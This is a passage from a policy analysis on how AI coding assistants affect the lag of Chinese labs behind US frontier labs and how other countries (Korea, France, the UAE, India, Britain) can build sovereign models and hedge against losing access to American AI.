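Yao called Chinese labs experts at getting as much as possible out of a few chips within an existing framework, but said they lacked the appetite for risk needed to define the next one. Such a lab can stay close behind the leaders as long as they keep releasing models it can learn from. That becomes harder if the leaders release less, or if the next advance depends mainly on having a lot of compute.

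### A worked example

Suppose that a leader is 3.5 points ahead, which is three months at Epoch's rate, and that both sides would gain 14 points a year without assistants. If assistants multiply the leader's pace by *s*<sub>L</sub> and the follower's by *s*<sub>F</sub>, the gap after a year, in points, is

$$G = 3.5 + 14\,(s_L - s_F)$$

Dividing it by the leader's new yearly gain, 14*s*<sub>L</sub>, and multiplying by 12 converts it into months. All the inputs are illustrative, including the assumption that assistants contributed nothing to the 14 points a year. They have probably contributed something to the real rate since 2024.

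| Leader's speed-up | Follower's speed-up | Gap after a year, in points | Gap after a year, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

If the leader and the follower speed up equally, the gap between them stays at 3.5 points. Measured in time, it shrinks to 2.4 months, but only because the leader now covers those points faster. If the leader's speed-up is 1.4, the follower also needs 1.4 to keep the gap in points constant, but only 1.3 to keep the gap in time at three months over the first year.

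A speed-up of only 1.1 for the leader is hard to believe, given the estimate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. If the leader's speed-up were 1.7 and the follower's were 1.25, the gap would reach 9.8 points, or 4.9 months. The truth is probably closer to this case, or to the one where the leader's speed-up is 1.4 and the follower's is 1.1, than to the case where the follower gains more.

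An equal speed-up would not narrow the gap if a chip shortage already made the follower slower. Suppose that without assistants the follower would gain 12 points a year and the leader 14. If assistants made both 1.25 times as fast, the follower would gain 15 points a year and the leader 17.5, and the gap would grow to 6 points, or 4.1 months.

However, the example assumes that the follower has to find its improvements independently. If it mainly copies what the leader has already done, its lag is the time it needs to copy each advance. When copying takes three months, an assistant that makes it 1.1 times as fast cuts the lag to 2.7 months, however fast the leader is moving. With the leader at 1.4, the gap would be about 4.5 points instead of the 7.7 in the table. Real labs do some of both, so a follower's prospects depend a great deal on how much it can still copy.

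In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about that summer. If the leaders had been pulling away, new Chinese models should have lagged further behind, but by Raschka's measure the lag fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These are only two releases from one company, but the shorter lag fits better with Chinese developers copying the leaders, or with both sides speeding up by similar amounts, than with the leaders gaining much more from assistants than their followers.

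### The gap if access ended

If Chinese labs lost access to American coding assistants, the gap would not change immediately, because their existing models would not get worse. It would grow later, as the labs progressed more slowly than they would have with the assistants. The current three-month gap is therefore weak evidence of how much Chinese labs depend on American tools. It could be small because the labs don't need the assistants, or because they use them heavily.

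The earlier speed-ups give an idea of the difference. They assume that the foreign assistant makes coding three times faster and the substitute makes it twice as fast. With the leader at 1.4, and again starting from 3.5 points, the gap after a year would be:

| | Better-supplied lab | Lab short of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the foreign assistant | 5.6 points, 3.4 months | 7.6 points, 4.6 months |
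| Switches to the substitute | 6.6 points, 4.0 months | 8.0 points, 4.9 months |
| Has no assistant at all | 9.1 points, 5.6 months | 9.1 points, 5.6 months |

On these assumptions, the switch adds about 18 days to the better-supplied lab's lag and about a week to the lag of the lab short of chips. The method that allows a lab to rearrange its work would roughly double both figures. In either case, the shortage of chips matters more than the switch. Losing every assistant would be far more serious, but that would not happen to a lab that can download Kimi K3.

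Much depends on whether the substitute really is two thirds as fast, which probably varies with the length of the task. METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, each model can complete with a 50% success rate. Using this data, Mozilla found that open models were about 4.4 months behind and that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla thinks either kind of model will do for jobs of less than eight hours. It has a stake in the answer because it campaigns for open software, but the British tests showed a similar pattern, with open models trailing by more in the long simulated attacks than in the short tasks. A lab would lose little by switching if its engineers hand over an hour's work at a time, but much more if they ask an agent to rebuild a whole training pipeline. Labs will probably assign more of these long tasks as the models improve.

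The substitute would also be further behind the frontier. If American companies hold their best models back for two months, and Chinese models are three months behind the best public ones, a Chinese engineer with access to Claude uses a model two months behind the best American private models. Without access, the engineer uses one about five months behind. Chinese labs can reduce this lag by using their own unreleased models.

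Ending access for everyone in China could also hurt the labs by leaving them less compute for research. Programmers who now use Claude on American servers would move to Chinese tools, which run on the chips that Lin said were already stretched by daily demand. The companies would gain revenue and feedback, but they would have to buy more compute to avoid taking it from research. A complete cutoff would also end the distillation of new American models, and benchmark scores would not distinguish the effect of that loss from the effect of losing help with coding.

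Anthropic's tighter enforcement since September may eventually provide some evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, only two months behind Fable 5.1, but Moonshot had probably done much of the work before enforcement tightened. If losing Claude slows Chinese labs, the effect should start to appear in the models they release in 2027. By then the November rule on rented chips will also be in force, so the two effects will be difficult to separate.

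## What countries outside the United States and China can build and secure

A country without a frontier lab can build its own model in three ways. It can train one from scratch, continue training an open-weight model on a large amount of new text, or fine-tune an open-weight model on a smaller set of examples. All three give the country a model it can run and change on its own machines, but their costs are very different.

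### From scratch or from someone else's model

Adapting an existing model can take far less computing than training one from scratch, as Singapore's SEA-LION and Switzerland's Apertus show. Swiss researchers trained Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 million chip-hours. For a SEA-LION model of the same size, the Singapore team started with Llama and trained it on another 200 billion tokens to improve its handling of Southeast Asian languages. That took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly an eightieth as much, according to figures collected by Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the two projects.

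SEA-LION's chip time would have cost only $150,000 at $2 an hour, about the rate the Chinese company MiniMax reported for its chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, so most of the money probably goes to staff and data. An adapted model can be useful even if it is far from the frontier. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

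A country can also change its approach. The Singapore team trained its first two small models from scratch, partly to learn how and partly because the first Llama model's license ruled out commercial use. When models with looser licenses came out, the team switched to adapting them. It later cut its largest model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region could not afford to run the bigger one.

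A foreign coding assistant can help most with training a model from scratch, because that method needs the most software. Lu and colleagues warn that a government can buy chips but cannot easily buy software that trains a very large model on them efficiently. They think good software can easily double training efficiency, which for a lab with 1,000 chips is equivalent to adding another 1,000. With the other two methods, the assistant mainly helps collect and clean text, write practice tasks and score the results.

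A coding assistant cannot supply chips or electricity. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. An assistant also cannot easily make up for missing data. The SEA-LION team found no good test sets for Lao or Khmer and had to create its own, which took a lot of work by people who knew the languages.

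Experienced staff are hard to replace too. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. An agent can restart a failed run, but choosing the model's design depends largely on experience. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or even years.

### What governments are paying for

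By mid-2026, CNAS's index listed 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries. Data centers, supercomputers and other infrastructure made up 59% of them, models 32% and data collections 9%. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of all disclosed investment, and outside the ten biggest spenders a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals overstate actual spending because they include announced plans as well as money already spent.

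Most of the projects still depend on American companies. CNAS found that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those have an American one. So a country that builds a data center to avoid American cloud companies usually still relies on American chips. But chips that a country already has are harder to switch off than a hosted model.

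South Korea, France, the UAE and India have each taken a different approach. The figures below come from Woodward and Rogoyski, Lu and colleagues, Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026), and Chatham House. The amounts are not comparable because the UAE's covers all kinds of AI investment, at home and abroad.

| Country | Money | Chips | Main foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
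| South Korea | $3.5 billion planned for a frontier model | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips planned | Nvidia |
| France | Mistral is a private company | 3,000 Nvidia H200s for Mistral Large 3 | Nvidia |
| UAE | About $148 billion since early 2024 | 4,096 Nvidia H100s for Falcon-H1 | American chips and export conditions |
| India | $1.25 billion national strategy | Includes a supercomputer paid for by the UAE | Foreign capital and chips |

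### South Korea

South Korea's government started a competition in June 2025 to build a national model at least 95% as good as the world's best. It chose five teams, planned to eliminate some at each stage and gave chips to those that remained.

The second evaluation, in August 2026, went fairly well. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that a model from the start-up Motif ranked tenth worldwide on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, higher than any other from outside the United States and China. The science ministry still eliminated Motif because its model did less well on usability. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage advanced.

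Motif may also have had the best Korean substitute for a foreign coding model. A ministry official said its model came close to the global leaders on difficult coding and agent benchmarks, Ahn (2026) reports in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지* ("LG AI Research, SKT and Upstage are the final three"). The official gave no scores, and experience with Chinese models shows that a model can do well on coding benchmarks and still disappoint engineers in daily use.

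In August the ministry said Korean models were catching up with the best in the world, but by the end of September it was reviewing the whole project. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had already said the project's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". On 2 October the ministry announced a separate frontier project with a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), with 3.9 trillion for the 10,000 chips and 800 billion for training data. The government would invest the money in return for shares in the companies, which would have to match it.

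The new project is meant to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which is more realistic than matching the best American ones. Reflection built Beam, which is not a frontier model, with about as many chips as the Korean project would use, though Korea's chips would be faster. Woodward and Rogoyski consider 100,000 chips the normal size of a frontier cluster in 2026.

President Lee Jae Myung included the project in his budget speech on 2 November and asked parliament to pass the budget within a month. Stan (2026) reports in *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'* that Lee still wanted the model to reach world-leading performance. The original competition will continue, with a greater focus on models for particular industries. The ministry expects to pick two finalists in February 2027.

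Critics doubt that Korea needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the other with few users. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the first project was already supposed to produce a frontier model. "Today's frontier and next year's frontier are different," he said in Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Choi wants the government to define its goal and say how long it expects the work to take. If the project needs two years to match the Chinese models of late 2026, its model will be two years behind its rivals when it arrives.

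### France, the UAE and India

Mistral is a Paris company rather than a government program, but governments outside France build on its models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index, counts six national model projects based wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. None of the six was announced between February 2025 and the end of that year, though Morocco has since agreed to develop Arabic and Amazigh models with the company. Mistral also makes coding models, including the open-weight Devstral, which give Europe its own alternative to Claude and Codex. They would be the natural first choice for a European lab that lost access to both and did not want to rely on a Chinese model.

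The UAE has much more money. It paid for the Falcon family of models and has an agreement with the United States for a data center campus of up to five gigawatts. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Yet even with this money and American chips, an Abu Dhabi university and the company G42 started from a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to build K2-Think, a reasoning model they released in September 2025.

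India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. Its best-known models come from Sarvam, which trains them on Indian languages for uses such as health care and education. Woodward and Rogoyski describe India's aim as building useful models rather than ones that match the frontier. Losing Claude Code would hinder that aim less than it would hinder Korea's new project. A team that wants a good Hindi model has to find Hindi text and people who can judge the model's answers, and the best American coding model is not much better than a Chinese one at helping with either.

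### How allies reacted to the June shutdown

The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Évian, France. President Emmanuel Macron said he had pleaded forcefully for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. Newsday (2026) reports that he warned American AI companies could lose value if access to their products could be turned off like a light switch. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that on 17 June he discussed a way around the ban with the other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Under this plan, "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would get access to the restricted models.

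Macron did not get a lasting guarantee. The first exemptions covered only American organizations, and the matter probably became less urgent for most governments once Fable was back.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian model company Cohere, called renting AI a national security risk in an interview with Nolan (2026), *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*. Cohere lets customers run its models in their own data centers, even without an internet connection, and cannot switch them off. Gomez does not think every country can own all the necessary technology, and he wants democracies to fund a few companies and share the results. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Upstage's founder, Sung Kim, said Korea had to become as self-reliant as it could. Both men sell alternatives and have an obvious interest in making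 this case, but users did lose the models overnight, as Gomez says he had long feared.

Japan's government suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity. Using OpenAI would protect Japan from a problem at Anthropic, but not from another American order.

Changes in what allies did after the shutdown are harder to find. Korea's frontier project is the largest new commitment, but officials there mostly attributed it to the rapid progress of AI since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Cohere agreed to buy the German company Aleph Alpha that same month, two months before the order. According to CNAS, governments began 41 projects in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months, but its count stops in June, too early to show a response. The shutdown may have made these plans easier to defend, but there is little evidence yet that it led to many new ones.

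### Guarantees and second suppliers

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries protect themselves in several layers. Governments should negotiate guarantees of access, run capable models on machines within the country, keep open-weight models in reserve and share larger facilities with their neighbors. They should also train skilled people and keep up basic cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski's main concern is defending hospitals, power grids and government networks from hackers, but most of these layers could also protect a lab that depends on a foreign coding assistant.

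A guarantee of continued access costs the least money. Woodward and Rogoyski want the United States to publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies first, exempt them where possible and offer them a remedy. Customers should also ask suppliers for notice and time to switch. But a supplier has to obey its own government whatever its contracts promise, so only an agreement between governments could have helped in June. The American government could demand concessions in return, as it did from the UAE, and could break its promise in a crisis. It deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate for years, and after stopping in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service. Europe built its own navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States.

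A sovereign lab that builds models would need a guarantee of access that also lifts the suppliers' ban on developing competing models. Otherwise, the lab could have guaranteed access to Claude and still be unable to use it lawfully for its main work.

Using several suppliers is also fairly cheap for a lab. The main costs are a second subscription and engineers' time to keep both tools working with its code. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, plus an open-weight model. Two American suppliers would not protect a lab from an order covering all American models. Buying Claude through a different cloud company would not help either, since the June order applied to Anthropic itself.

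### Stored models and a regional coding model

A stored copy of an open-weight model is better protection, but the lab also needs machines that can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for large clusters implies a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 chips would cost $2 million to $3 million. A few hundred engineers might need several such sets. The Korean government plans to give each finalist in its first competition 1,000 chips throughout 2027, so one 64-chip set would use about 6% of a finalist's supply. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the cost for a whole government at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

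A saved copy goes out of date. If a lab saved the best open model in December 2026, when it was about three months behind the frontier, and never replaced it, the lab would be about 15 months behind a year later. It could download newer models as long as companies kept publishing them, but that is uncertain. China may limit exports, Meta has judged its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signaled that it may publish less. In July, the United States was also reported to be considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a website or cloud company to keep offering them.

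A lab or a group of countries could also train its own coding model, starting from an open-weight one. The cost depends mainly on the reinforcement learning stage and has risen fast. MiniMax spent about 258,000 chip-hours and $530,000 on this stage for its M1 model in 2025. Reflection used 10,500 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours, 27 times as many. At MiniMax's hourly price, that would cost about $14 million, not counting practice tasks, failed attempts and staff. Several European countries could easily afford this together, and one rich country could afford it alone.

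Persuading engineers to use the model would be harder. Lu and colleagues list programming among the fields where a few suppliers dominate, and they doubt that governments can compete there. A government could still reasonably pay for a domestic coding model as insurance, but it would have to compare it honestly with the latest Chinese open model. If the Chinese model is better and the lab already has a copy, the domestic one adds protection only if new Chinese models stop being available.

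### Practice without the assistant

Labs can also make sure their engineers can work without an assistant. This may be harder than it sounds, since many programmers in METR's second trial avoided doing some tasks without AI. By the earlier estimate, a well-supplied lab gets about 80% as much done without an assistant, so practicing this way one day in 20 would reduce its progress by only about 1%.

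The lab would learn more on those days by using its stored substitute than by working without an assistant. Engineers would find out which scripts break and which tasks the substitute handles badly, and could fix some of these problems before an emergency. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests of this kind for important government systems. Practice shortens the switch to the substitute but cannot make up for the loss of speed.

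Britain has or is building several of these protections. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, it tests models at its AI Security Institute, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model. It still lost access to Fable in June, along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that for a country this well equipped, the remaining problem is mostly diplomatic.

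### The case for building anyway

Woodward and Rogoyski think countries starting with little should not try to train a frontier model. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and the money would protect a country better if spent on the other layers. Waiting also makes any given model cheaper to train. They cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for the same performance about every eight months, so a country that waits a year needs only about 35% as much.

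The best argument for building models now is that teams learn how by collecting data, running experiments and recovering from failures. A country that waits five years will be able to buy cheaper chips, but it will have nobody with this experience. Lu and colleagues call what a country loses by waiting "capability debt". If developers then stop releasing open-weight models, or another government cuts off access to a hosted one, the country will have to start from the beginning. Countries with experienced teams can also judge foreign models better and bargain harder with the companies that sell them. Bae adds that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could become much wider.

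This argument supports a small project more strongly than a large one. Singapore's team learned the whole process from models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, then decided not to compete with frontier models. Korea's $3.5 billion is harder to justify on these grounds because its first competition already gave several teams experience. The new project has to produce a model that people would choose over a free Chinese one, or at least one that Korea would want if Chinese models became unavailable.

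Coding assistants make small projects easier, since a team needs fewer programmers. But a team that has Claude write its training software may learn less from the work, so the country may get less of the experience it was paying for.
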